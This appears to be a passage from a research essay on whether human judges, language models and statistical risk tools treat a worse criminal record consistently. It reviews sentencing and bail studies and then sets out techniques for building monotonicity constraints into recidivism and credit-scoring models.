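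*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) is the study closest to the 2023 bail data. It tested GPT-5.2 on 300 short criminal cases written from the COMPAS records, with real charges, ages and numbers of prior offenses. The researchers changed the defendant's name or race, the source of a risk assessment, or the framing of the question. Each kind of change altered the model's decisions more often than it had in the study's invented cases, although the figures for those cases were averages over 11 models. None of these changes makes a defendant's record worse, so the study can't show a reversal. But it suggests that a rerun of the bail test on GPT-5.2 would need controls, because some answers would probably change for reasons unrelated to the added crime.

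In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested sentence lengths in months on a much larger scale. They took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed facts that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They tested 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions and found inconsistency and bias in every model. A model's release date had no significant effect on its fairness, so it would be unwise to assume that newer models pass a monotonicity check. The same method could test direction by adding a recent conviction instead of changing an irrelevant fact.

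For short bail cases like those from 2023, a violation rate near 30% seems unlikely. GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those in OptimismBench, was inconsistent on only 5% of suspects. Recognizing that three felonies are worse than two is also easier than ranking two descriptions of a student preparing for an exam. A full case file is harder to judge, and GPT-5.2's guilt ratings still depended on the order in which it read two short passages.

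## How consistently human judges weigh criminal history

Whether a violation rate of 1% or 5% should worry a court depends partly on how often a human judge would make the same mistake. Judges are well known to be inconsistent, but in different ways. Two judges may disagree, with one giving a burglar two years and the other giving him four. The same judge may give him two years on Monday and three on Friday. A judge may also move in the wrong direction, giving him two years when the sentence would have been 18 months if the burglar had one more conviction. Monotonicity checks test for this third kind of error, but researchers have mostly measured disagreement between judges.

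### Fifty judges and the same defendants

Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, mailed up to 30 case reports to each of 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont and asked for a sentence in every case. The first 20 reports described real defendants under false names. These are some of the prison terms the judges chose, leaving out fines and supervision:

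| Offense | Harshest | Median | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-sharking and tax offenses | 20 years | 10 years | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Selling heroin | 10 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| Theft from an interstate shipment | 7½ years | 3 years | Probation |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years | Probation | Probation |

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. Across all 48 sentences for the bank robbery, two judges picked at random would differ by an average of 49 months.

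Few of the judges were consistently harsh or consistently lenient. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the sentences in 13 cases and found that 29 of the 50 judges had an average rank close to the middle. But 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. Each judge may have weighed the facts consistently but differently from the other judges. However, each judge sentenced each defendant only once, so the same pattern could also come from judges whose sentences varied from day to day.

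Judges gave these sentences only on paper. A few of the sentences were unlawful, which suggests that some judges took less care than they would have in court. Partridge and Eldridge still thought the spread reasonably approximated what happened in courtrooms. The study also predates the federal sentencing table, so it is weak evidence of how much federal judges disagree now.

The last ten reports came in two versions, and the researchers divided the judges at random between them. In a gambling case, both versions listed the same four arrests, but three had led to convictions in one version and only one had in the other. The judges who saw three convictions gave clearly harsher sentences, and nine of those 23 judges gave a harsher sentence than any judge in the other group. In a second case, the defendant was a heroin addict with either three convictions or none. Many judges wanted more information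 before sentencing him, and the 22 usable sentences showed no significant difference between the two versions.

In the gambling case, a longer record made sentences harsher on average. No judge sentenced both versions, so the results can't show whether any one judge would have given a lighter sentence for the longer record.

The same study did ask judges to reconsider a single fact, but it was the defendant's plea, not his criminal record. After sentencing a defendant who had pleaded guilty to possessing stolen mail, the judges said how they would have sentenced him if he had gone to trial and continued to deny involvement. In a fraud or stolen-securities case where a jury had convicted the defendant, they said what sentence they would have given after a guilty plea.

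| Change | Same sentence | Expected direction | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From guilty plea to trial | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| From trial to guilty plea | 24 | 19 | 0 |

This is close to a monotonicity check on human judges, and they passed it. None of the 76 answers was a violation, but the true violation rate could still be around 4%, or somewhat higher because many judges answered both questions. Both questions were also on the same sheet, so the judges probably knew about both versions before they chose either sentence, which made the test easier. A language model that sees two versions of a case in one conversation has the same advantage.

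The judges also considered what they would do if a young heroin dealer turned out to be an addict himself. Five would have lowered the sentence, one would have raised it, 15 would have kept it the same, and 12 would have sent him for observation first. Addiction can lawfully raise or lower a sentence, so the one increase isn't a mistake.

### What a long record added

Five years later, *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) used a national survey to estimate how much federal judges differed in the weight they gave to a criminal record. It reported interviews with 264 judges and analyzed the answers of 208 who had sentenced 16 invented defendants. Each description gave seven facts, including the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the plea, and the defendant's record (no arrests, or 12 arrests with four convictions).

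The facts of the case explained 45% of the variation in prison terms. Another 21% came from some judges being harsher overall than others. The remaining 34% came mostly from judges reacting differently to the same fact, but it also included any randomness in their answers. Differences in how judges treated the type of crime made up 11.7% of the total variation, and differences in how they treated the criminal record made up 4.8%.

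That 4.8% sounds small, but it implies large differences between judges. On average, the long record added 42 months. The paper's figures put the total variance of the prison terms at about 33.5 (in years squared), so the standard deviation of the record's effect from one judge to another was roughly

2 × √(0.048 × 33.5) ≈ 2.5 years

or 30 months. The 2 is there because the variance counts distances from the midpoint between the short and long records, while the effect is the whole gap. Random variation would raise the estimates for all the facts by about the same amount. The smallest of them, for the plea, was 1.0%, so chance probably accounts for no more than about a fifth of the 4.8%.

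If the judges' individual effects followed a bell curve with an average of 42 months and a standard deviation of about 30, about 6% to 8% of the judges would have given *shorter* sentences to defendants with the long record. But the distribution probably isn't a bell curve, because judges who give long sentences are likely to add more months for everything, which stretches only the upper end. The true number of such judges could be zero, and the published averages aren't enough to determine it.

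The survey also could not show a clear violation by any judge, because no two of the 16 defendants differed only in their record. The researchers chose the combinations of facts to estimate each fact's average effect from a small number of cases. This saves time but can produce misleading results. Ringleaders who pleaded guilty got an average of 8.0 years and those who went to trial got 7.6, as if judges punished a guilty plea. Clancy and colleagues present this as a real interaction between role and plea. But every ringleader who pleaded guilty to robbery had a long record, and every ringleader convicted of robbery at trial had none. For fraud, the records were reversed. If a long record adds more time to a robbery sentence than to a fraud sentence, the same averages would appear even if no judge penalized a plea.

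The researchers also estimated the effect of records between the two extremes, using judges' separate ratings of how much each should matter:

| Record | Difference from the average sentence (months) |
|---|---|
| No past record | −21 |
| No record, but suspected | 0 |
| One arrest, no convictions | −6 |
| Multiple arrests, no convictions | +1 |
| Five arrests, one conviction | +9 |
| Twelve arrests, four convictions | +21 |

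The order is right except in one place, where a person with an arrest gets six months less than someone who is only under suspicion. This is hard to call an error, because the judges may have taken "suspected" to mean that the police believed the person was a career criminal who had never been caught, and no law makes one old arrest worse than that.

Disagreement between judges can give the defendant with the worse record the shorter sentence, even if no individual judge violates monotonicity. Suppose each of the 48 judges who sentenced the bank robber in 1974 would add exactly 42 months for a long record. If two otherwise identical robbers, one with the long record and one without, came before different judges picked at random, the robber with the long record would get the shorter sentence about 27% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the 42 months comes from a different survey,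 which was about time actually served.

### English magistrates and repeated cases

Researchers have to give a judge the same case twice to measure how inconsistent that judge is. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and Jailing the Fast and Frugal Way*, did this with 81 English magistrates. Magistrates decide the great majority of criminal cases in England and Wales, and most are part-time volunteers without a law degree. They usually sit in small groups, but in this study each decided alone. They chose release, release with conditions, or custody for each defendant.

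The magistrates read 41 short cases, and seven of these were repeats under a new name. Dhami measured their consistency with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of repeated cases that got the same decision and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means no better than chance. The average was 0.69. Given how often the magistrates chose each option, this corresponds to the same decision on roughly 82% of the repeats, so they changed their minds on about 18%.

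Consistency varied widely between magistrates. Twenty-nine were perfectly consistent, while 12 had a kappa below 0.40, though some of that range is due to chance because each magistrate had only seven repeats. Magistrates rated their certainty at 8.3 out of 10 on average, but neither certainty nor experience made a significant difference to consistency.

They also disagreed with one another. In a typical case, 31% departed from the most common decision. (The thesis also says that the average magistrate departed from it in 15 of 27 cases, or 55%. The two averages should match, so one of them is probably wrong.)

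Each description gave nine facts: the defendant's sex, race and age, the offense, the prosecutor's request, previous convictions together with bail record, the strength of the evidence, community ties, and whether the police had already granted bail. Dhami tested three models of how magistrates used them. One added up all nine facts with different weights, and another counted how many pointed toward a harsher decision. The third, called the Matching Heuristic, checked a few facts in order of importance and stopped at the first one with a critical value:

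restrict if fact 1 is critical, or fact 2 is critical, … or fact K is critical

Here "restrict" means either custody or release with conditions. If none of the K facts was critical, the model predicted release without conditions. It described and predicted the magistrates' decisions better than the two models that used all the facts, and it typically based each decision on a single fact. Some magistrates relied on facts that the bail law mentions, while others relied on facts about the defendant or on what the police and prosecutor wanted.

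A magistrate who decided this way would do well on a monotonicity check. An extra conviction could lead to a more lenient decision only if the better record were the critical value, which would be bizarre. But a magistrate who looked only at the prosecutor's request would also pass every test of criminal history, so a human benchmark would also have to report how much decisions respond to criminal history.

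Real hearings gave similar results. Dhami timed 20 of them in one session, and the average decision took just over three minutes. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, a later paper on bail decisions in two courts, Dhami found that a simple rule again predicted the outcomes better than a model based on due process. The courts were "passing the buck" by following the police, the prosecution and the previous bench, whose decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. If the bench follows the prosecutor, and the prosecutor's request doesn't depend much on the defendant's record, then the record has little influence on the bench either.

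### Why court records can't show a violation

Courts have made millions of real decisions, but these can't directly show a monotonicity violation. That would require comparing two versions of one case that differ only in the defendant's criminal record, and a court sees only one version. A man who comes back three years later with another conviction is also older and faces a new charge, perhaps with a different lawyer.

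Comparing different defendants doesn't reliably show whether a judge weighs criminal history consistently. Suppose a judge releases a man with four convictions and jails a man with three. The first may have had a job, a reliable sister to stay with and a weak case against him. The judge would have known all this, but the database might contain only the number of convictions. A statistician can match defendants on everything in the database and still miss the reason the judge treated them differently.

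Some courts assign cases to judges at random, which makes it possible to measure how much judges disagree. The Washington, D.C., drug cases that Lowe and colleagues used were assigned this way. Because the judges received similar groups of defendants, large differences in sentencing must come from the judges. But the defendants' criminal histories were not assigned at random. To test in the same way whether a worse record moves sentences in the right direction, a court would have to show some judges a false criminal history, which no court could do to a real defendant.

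*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the best-known study of bail data, has the same limit. The researchers trained a model on New York City cases to predict who would miss court. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next-riskiest.

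This is good evidence that judges rank defendants badly by risk, but it doesn't show that they treat an extra conviction as a reason for leniency. A judge could produce the same pattern while always counting convictions against the defendant, either by giving them too little weight or by being swayed by something that doesn't predict behavior, such as how the defendant looked in the courtroom.

### Judges, a risk score and a language model

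Having fewer violations than human judges would not make a risk score better at the job. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. In randomly chosen cases, the judge also received a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, the points-based risk tool described earlier.

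The researchers counted a decision as correct if the judge required cash from someone who would otherwise have missed court or been arrested again, or released on a signature someone who would not have. They could not observe what people given cash bail would have done without it. But because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, the share of people who would get into trouble if released on a signature should be the same in both groups. Let C be the share given cash bail, M the share released who then got into trouble, and U the share given cash bail unnecessarily. Then

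change in U = change in C + change in M

and both terms on the right are observable. Suppose that the recommendations raise cash bail from 28% to 30% of cases and lower the share released who get into trouble from 20% to 19%. The two extra points of cash bail have prevented only one point of mistaken releases, so unnecessary cash bail has gone up by one point.

In the actual trial, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The judge disagreed with the tool in slightly over 30% of cases without seeing its recommendations, and seeing them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. When the two disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. Following the tool alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have required more people to post cash unnecessarily. Replacing the judge with a large language model also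 gave worse results.

Adding a conviction can never lower a Public Safety Assessment score, so the tool always passes a test of whether a worse record leads to a more lenient judgment. It still made worse decisions than a human judge, though nobody knows how often that judge would fail the same test. A judge at a hearing has information beyond the nine facts the tool uses, and the benefit of using it may outweigh the harm of occasionally treating a worse record more leniently.

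### People with no legal training

Fluri and colleagues adapted the question in their bail experiment from *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018). Dressel and Farid gave online volunteers short descriptions of defendants from the COMPAS data and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Each volunteer judged 50 defendants. Individual volunteers were right a little over 60% of the time. The majority vote of 20 volunteers on each defendant was right 67% of the time, slightly more often than the COMPAS score, at 65%. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well.

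The volunteers learned after every answer whether they were right, feedback that no judge gets. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, the 2020 follow-up, found that people did worse without this feedback, and that algorithms outperformed people more clearly when both had more information about each defendant.

The improvement from pooling suggests that the volunteers disagreed and that many of their errors canceled out. The volunteers judged only descriptions that matched real records, never edited copies, so the results can't show how often an added conviction made a volunteer *less* worried. The study would be easy to extend because its descriptions are the same kind that GPT-3.5-turbo was given in 2023.

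### Could a petty offense make a bad record look better?

There is a psychological reason to think that people might sometimes move in the wrong direction. When people form an overall impression, they often seem to average the pieces of information instead of adding them up. Suppose that someone rates the seriousness of armed robbery at 9 out of 10 and shoplifting at 2. With equal weights, the two rules give different results for a record that contains both:

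| Record | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Armed robbery | 9 | 9 |
| Armed robbery and shoplifting | 11 | 5.5 |

A judge who adds up the seriousness of each offense would treat the second defendant as slightly worse, while one who averages would see his crimes as fairly minor overall. Averaging produces a reversal whenever the new offense is less serious than the average of the existing ones, so reversals are most likely when a petty offense is added to a grave record.

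*The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) found this averaging in judgments of penalties. People rated a $750 fine plus two hours of community service as less severe than the $750 fine alone, but people who chose between the two penalties side by side generally recognized that the combination was harsher. In a test, a judge who sees both records together will notice that one contains everything in the other and more, and the averaging may disappear.

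Judges may not average crimes the way people do when rating the severity of a fine, because setting a prison sentence is a very different task and a sentencing judge knows that a longer record counts against the defendant. The judges in the gambling case treated extra convictions as aggravating, but those were not minor convictions added to a grave one. A proper test would ask one group of judges to sentence a defendant with a single conviction for armed robbery, ask another group to sentence the same defendant with an added conviction for shoplifting, and compare the sentences. The same pair would be worth trying on a language model, since it has learned from text written by people who may average crimes.

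### What to compare a model with

Magistrates' inconsistency gives a rough estimate of how often they would fail a monotonicity check. They changed about 18% of their decisions when nothing in the case had changed. If those changes were as likely to be lenient as harsh, about 9% of repeats got a more lenient decision. If the repeat instead included one more minor conviction, which the magistrate barely noticed, the violation rate would still be close to 9%, purely from inconsistency. A more serious added conviction would lower the rate by making more of the second decisions harsher.

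By comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo's decisions contained violations in between 1% and 5% of the pairs where one was possible. An obsolete language model may therefore have done better than experienced magistrates, at least on short written cases. The comparison is very uncertain. The magistrates had a third option, release with conditions, which gave them more ways to change their decisions, and their answers in the booklet affected no real defendants. Some of the edits to the model's cases were also large. But the estimate makes it hard to argue that a few reversals put a system below the standard human judges meet.

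The right comparison also depends on what a court wants to know. If it wants to know whether a model treats a longer record as worse, the tester should compare the model with individual judges who each decide both versions of a case. Testing whether defendants would be treated more fairly requires a comparison with the whole courthouse, where the outcome also depends on which judge a defendant gets. The bank robbery figures suggest that the rate of human decisions moving in the wrong direction could be much higher by this second measure. Using a single model for everyone would remove the disagreement between judges, but any mistake it made would affect every defendant in the same position.

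The missing experiment would not be especially difficult to run. The 1974 judges received five cases a week for six weeks. On the same schedule, researchers could present the two versions of a case a month apart, with different names and many other cases in between. As in a test of a language model, some cases should be exact repeats, and the added conviction should stay in the same part of the file. If 80 judges each read ten pairs, a violation rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, or somewhat more because each judge contributes several pairs. Researchers could then give the same files to a language model.

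## Building the right direction into risk models

The designer of a risk model can guarantee that an extra conviction will never lower a defendant's risk score, whereas no court can guarantee that a judge will never treat one as a reason for leniency. A *monotonicity constraint* prevents a model's output from moving in the wrong direction when a chosen input changes and the others stay the same. The designer chooses the inputs and the direction in which each should move the output, then either uses a formula that always follows those directions or trains an ordinary model and corrects any violations.

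### Formulas that cannot move the wrong way

The simplest constrained model is a points scale:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ, with every w ≥ 0

Each input must be coded so that a larger value is worse for the defendant, and no weight can be negative. Making a fact worse then either adds points or changes nothing. This holds for every possible defendant, including people unlike anyone in the training data, and anyone can confirm it by reading the weights. The drawback is that a tenth felony has to add as many points as the first.

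An additive model avoids this by replacing each weight with a curve:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

*Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) built each curve from straight lines joining 20 points. If no point is lower than the one to its left, the curve never falls. The same software can fit lattice models, which are look-up tables that have one dimension per input and estimate the values between entries. A lattice can represent combined effects, such as a long record mattering more for a young defendant, and it stays monotone if neighboring entries are in the right order.

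Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. To keep the score from falling as the number of felonies rises, the software rejects any split that would give people with more felonies a lower value, and stops later splits from undoing that order. Every tree is then monotone in the number of felonies, so their sum is too.

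Neural networks pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums, so they are monotone in an input if every weight between that input and the output is positive. (The function that each layer applies to its sums must also never fall, which is true of the usual choices.) Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, let the training program adjust an ordinary number w but had the network use

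τ(w) = w if w > 1, and e^(w−1) otherwise

which is always positive. They left the first-layer weights free for inputs such as age, where they didn't want to impose a direction.

Positive weights can restrict a network too much. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) point out that a network with positive weights and ReLU layers, a very common type, can only curve upward. Each extra conviction would then have to add at least as much to the score as the one before, when usually it adds less. Cole and Williamson used a different type of layer, whose output can level off.

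### Penalties, proofs and corrections

Another approach is to leave the model free but penalize it during training whenever its output slopes the wrong way. The monotonic neural additive model, introduced by Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, is an additive model in which each curve is a small neural network. Training minimizes

ℓ + λh₁ + ηh₂

where ℓ is the ordinary prediction loss and the other two terms are penalties:

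h₁ = Σ max(0, −f′ₐ(x))²

h₂ = Σ max(0, f′ᵥ(x) − f′ᵤ(x))²

The first penalty covers every input *a* whose increase must never lower the risk, and it is positive wherever that input's curve slopes downward. The second covers pairs in which *u* is more serious than *v*, such as felonies (*u*) and misdemeanors (*v*), and it is positive wherever the curve for misdemeanors is steeper than the curve for felonies. Each penalty is a sum over evenly spaced values of x.

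The program then repeats four steps:

1. Train the model with λ and η at zero.
2. Calculate h₁ and h₂.
3. If h₁ is positive, increase λ. If h₂ is positive, increase η. Retrain.
4. Stop when both penalties are zero.

A slope of −0.05 at one value adds 0.0025 to h₁. This raises the training loss by only 0.0025 when λ is 1, but by 2.5 when λ is 1,000. At that point, flattening the curve usually gives a lower total loss.

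The published pseudocode stops as soon as *either* penalty reaches zero, which must be a slip, because the procedure described in the text continues until both do. Chen and Ye also replace the 0 inside each max with 0.00001, which as written allows very slight slopes in the wrong direction. The finished curves are therefore worth checking. For a count, this only requires listing the curve's value at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to the highest number allowed, and confirming that it never falls.

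Such a list is impractical for a network that mixes its inputs, and a penalty alone can leave violations that are hard to find. Liu and colleagues trained a network on the COMPAS data with a penalty and plotted its predictions for one defendant. When they changed one of four counts of past offenses at a time, the predicted risk rose with each count. But a search program found a version of the same defendant with fewer offenses and a higher predicted risk. A tester who changed only one fact at a time in that defendant's record would have missed this violation.

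They solve this by using an optimization program to search for the steepest downward slope anywhere in the allowed range of inputs. If the program proves that no downward slope exists, the network is monotone across that range. Otherwise they multiply the penalty by ten and retrain. For a network with 100 units in its first layer, the proof took less than four seconds. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a similar procedure that also applies the penalty at any points where it finds violations.

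A designer can also correct the scores of a finished model. Isotonic regression, described earlier for ladders, does this for a single input. The same idea works for several inputs if the designer lists every combination. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that doesn't need the list. A solver looks for violations each time the network makes a prediction, so that the software can adjust the result.

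| Method | What the designer does | Where the order holds |
|---|---|---|
| Points scale | Allows no negative weights | Everywhere |
| Additive or lattice model | Keeps the points or table entries in order | Everywhere |
| Boosted trees | Rejects splits in the wrong direction | Everywhere |
| Network with positive weights | Makes the relevant weights positive | Everywhere |
| Penalty on slopes | Retrains until the penalty disappears | Only at the values checked |
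| Penalty and proof | Also proves that no wrong slope remains | The whole range covered by the proof |
| Correction of a list of scores | Replaces them with the nearest ordered scores | Only the combinations in the list |

### Why models learn the wrong direction

The unconstrained recidivism models that Christakis and colleagues tested in 2022 broke about half of their rules, although committing more crimes presumably doesn't lower a person's risk of reoffending. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, attribute such failures to the small number of people with long records and to each further offense adding less risk than the one before. A model therefore has to detect very small differences in risk from very few cases when it scores people with long records.

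They tested this on simulated data in which the true relationship always rises:

y = log(c + x) + noise

x could stand for a person's number of past offenses. A larger c makes the curve flatter. Each run had 10,000 simulated people, most with an x of 0 or 1. Chen and Zhang calculated the average y for each value of x from 0 to 4 and recorded whether any averages were out of order. They did 1,000 runs for each c. The middle column below was calculated from the formula.

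| c | True increase from x = 3 to x = 4 | Runs with averages out of order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.118 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.074 | 10.4% |
| 15 | 0.054 | 15.8% |
| 20 | 0.043 | 21.6% |

In a typical run, only about 16 of the 10,000 people have an x of 4. With the noise level in this simulation, the average for 16 people is off by about 0.05. That error is less than half the true increase when c is 5, but larger than the true increase when c is 20. A flexible model trained on such data can easily fit a dip that is due to chance.

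Comparing two kinds of offense is harder still. In a simulation with two inputs, one of which mattered more, the averages gave the wrong ranking in at least one place in 69.2% of runs.

A larger sample would fix errors of this kind, but some wrong directions reflect real patterns in the data. In Chen and Ye's example from lending, people with several defaults struggle to get new credit, so the few who appear in a lender's records may be unusually safe.

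Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe a strong pattern of this kind in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*. In a trial of 435 patients with bladder cancer, the cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at the mildest stage but only 28.4% at the next. The researchers think the most likely reason is that doctors gave the sicker patients stronger treatment. They then ran what amounts to a monotonicity check, making one of seven facts worse for each patient. Ordinary boosted trees lowered the predicted risk in 47.5% of these tests. Logistic regression, a weighted sum much like a points scale, did so in 41.1%, so using a simple formula doesn't prevent the error unless the designer also restricts its weights.

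Courts could produce the same pattern by jailing or closely supervising the people with the worst records, and a model could then learn that a very bad record means low risk.

Constraints removed every violation in the cancer model without making it less accurate. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a patient whose cancer returned above one whose cancer did not, was 0.723 with constraints and 0.718 without. But the model still did not learn that a later stage is more dangerous. When risk falls in the data as an input rises, and the constraint forbids a downward slope, the best fit is usually a flat line. Stage fell to 17th of 18 inputs in importance, and Abbas and colleagues write that the constraint "silences" it.

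They regard this as correct, since the misleading pattern might disappear in a hospital that treats patients differently. It could be a problem in a court, because a model might learn to ignore felonies, and only a test of responsiveness would reveal this.

### Felonies and misdemeanors in the COMPAS data

Chen and Zhang compared three models on ProPublica's records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County. Barenstein found that this file includes too many reoffenders, so the models' error rates might differ on corrected data. Chen and Zhang left out race and sex, and capped the count of each kind of juvenile charge at three. The constrained model could not lower its risk estimate when a defendant had more juvenile felonies, more juvenile misdemeanors, more adult charges or a more serious current charge.

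| Model | Share of wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 33.7% |
| Additive model, unconstrained | 34.0% |
| Additive model, constrained | 33.4% |

The two additive models differ by 11 people in a test group of 1,803, which could easily be chance. The constraint did not measurably reduce accuracy, but the result is not good evidence that it improves accuracy.

The choice of method can affect accuracy more than whether a model is constrained. Liu and colleagues compared seven kinds of constrained model on similar data, and accuracy ranged from 66.3% for a lattice model to 68.8% for their own certified network. Constrained boosted trees reached 68.5%.

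In the unconstrained additive model, predicted risk moved in roughly the right direction for each kind of juvenile charge on its own, apart from a slow decline after the first felony. More seriously, the model gave misdemeanors much more weight than felonies. The constrained model reversed this because it also had to satisfy *pairwise monotonicity*, which requires one more felony to count at least as much as one more misdemeanor.

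There are two versions of that requirement, and the difference matters. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call pairwise monotonicity weak if it applies only when a person has equal numbers of both offenses, and strong if it applies to every record. The model above satisfies only the weak version. In their own experiment on the same data, they compared it with a model that satisfies the strong one. These are the contributions that juvenile offenses make to the predicted risk:

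| Juvenile record | Unconstrained | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One felony | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| One felony and one misdemeanor | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Two felonies | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Three felonies | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

Under the weak version, someone with two felonies can still get a lower score than someone with one felony and one misdemeanor. The first felony adds a lot to the score, but the second adds less than a first misdemeanor does. This is hard to avoid in an additive model with a separate curve for each type of offense. Under the strong version, if the felony curve goes flat at any point, the misdemeanor curve must be flat everywhere, so misdemeanors no longer affect the score.

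Chen and Ye's answer is to use one joint function for both offenses. This cost little, with 34.3% of predictions wrong compared with 33.5% for the weak version. A simpler alternative might be to change the inputs:

contribution = g(felonies) + h(felonies + misdemeanors)

If neither g nor h ever decreases, changing a misdemeanor to a felony can raise the first term but not lower it, and the total number of offenses stays the same. Both curves can still level off, and anyone can check that they never decrease by reading two short lists of numbers.

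It is less clear that a risk score *should* satisfy the strong version. Chen and Ye argue that without it, a person with one felony might choose to commit another felony instead of a misdemeanor, but few people plan crimes around the weights in a risk formula. The argument from justice is better, since a felony normally deserves more punishment. However, a risk score predicts behavior, and minor offenses may predict it better than serious ones. A designer who adds this constraint should state that it is a choice about fairness.

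### Credit scoring and fairness between groups

Lenders have more experience with these constraints than courts do. According to *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), they increasingly use boosted trees with a constraint on each input, for a reason that is "normative rather than statistical." A borrower who pays a bill sooner should not get a worse score for it, regardless of patterns in the data.

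Chen and Zhang tested their models on home-equity loan applications released by FICO, a credit-scoring company. Recent late payments should count against an applicant, and count more than old ones. The unconstrained additive model violated both rules. The constrained model satisfied them and was wrong in 27.0% of cases, compared with 27.3% for the unconstrained model.

Wang and Gupta found an example of the sparse-data problem in records of 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan. Only 122 people in the training data were three or more months behind on the bill the researchers examined. An unconstrained model rated people five or six months behind as less likely to default than people two or three months behind. With two inputs, fixing this barely changed accuracy, which went from 81.55% to 81.60%. With all 24 inputs, adding six constraints lowered accuracy on new cases from 82.02% to 80.86%.

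Wang and Gupta attribute that drop to chance, because accuracy on the training data hardly changed. They may be right, but the drop amounts to about 70 people in a test group of 6,000. If both models were tested on the same people, chance could explain a gap that large only if their predictions differed for a large share of the group. A designer should not assume that constraints never reduce accuracy.

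Monotonicity is a promise to individuals, and it does not ensure equal treatment of groups. Wang and Gupta imagine a funding agency that wants to favor poorer schools. It could fund poorer schools more often in every state and still fund richer schools more often nationally, if the richer schools are concentrated in states where funding is generous. They show that the gap has a limit. Suppose a score f never falls as z rises, where z marks the group that the rule should favor. For any two groups j and k, with k the one to favor,

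average of f in group j ≤ C × average of f in group k

where C is the largest ratio between how common any set of other characteristics is in group j and how common it is in group k. If the groups are alike in everything else, C is 1 and the favored group does at least as well on average. If some kinds of people are ten times as common in group j, the limit is too loose to help much. They also prove that correcting a finished model to the nearest monotone one can't make the average gap between neighboring groups worse, although a particular pair of groups can end up further apart.

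These results concern a constraint on group membership, and a constraint on criminal history does not give the same protection. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same behavior, their records will be longer, and a monotone score will turn those longer records into higher risk. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), another credit-scoring paper, warns that monotonicity constrains the direction of each input's effect but not the error rates for different groups.

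Trying to equalize outcomes between groups can also create monotonicity violations. In a simulated admissions system, Cole and Williamson trained a network to accept two groups at similar rates. Because good scores were more common in the majority group, the network gave many applicants with good scores a lower chance than applicants with worse scores. This adjustment reduced the majority's odds of admission from 2.58 times the minority's to 1.13 times. A version that also had to be monotone, so that a better score could never lower an applicant's chance, reached 1.11. On the COMPAS data, adding the monotonicity constraint left accuracy similar or slightly lower at a given level of group difference.

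### RisCanvi in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help decide on parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation programs. It scores each inmate on 43 facts, 23 of which can change over time, such as education. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, note that the current formula does not guarantee a lower score to an inmate who makes progress.

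The researchers built replacements from records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. The outcome was whether the person returned to prison for a new crime within five years, which is stricter than rearrest. One is a points scale. The researchers coded every fact so that a higher value means more risk, and allowed only zero or positive whole-number weights. The other uses CatBoost, a type of boosted trees, constrained in the same directions. They tested everything on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison.

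| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Boosted trees | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Points scale | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest of 78 points scales | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

"Wrongly flagged" is the share of people who stayed out of prison whom the model predicted would return, and "missed" is the share of people who returned whom it predicted would not. Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight. It is more informative here than plain accuracy because a model that predicted no one would return would be right 71% of the time.

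The new models are much better at identifying people who return, but they also wrongly flag more people. The points scale wrongly flagged roughly 570 people in the test group, compared with about 70 for the current tool. Whether the new models are an improvement depends on what the prison does with a high score.

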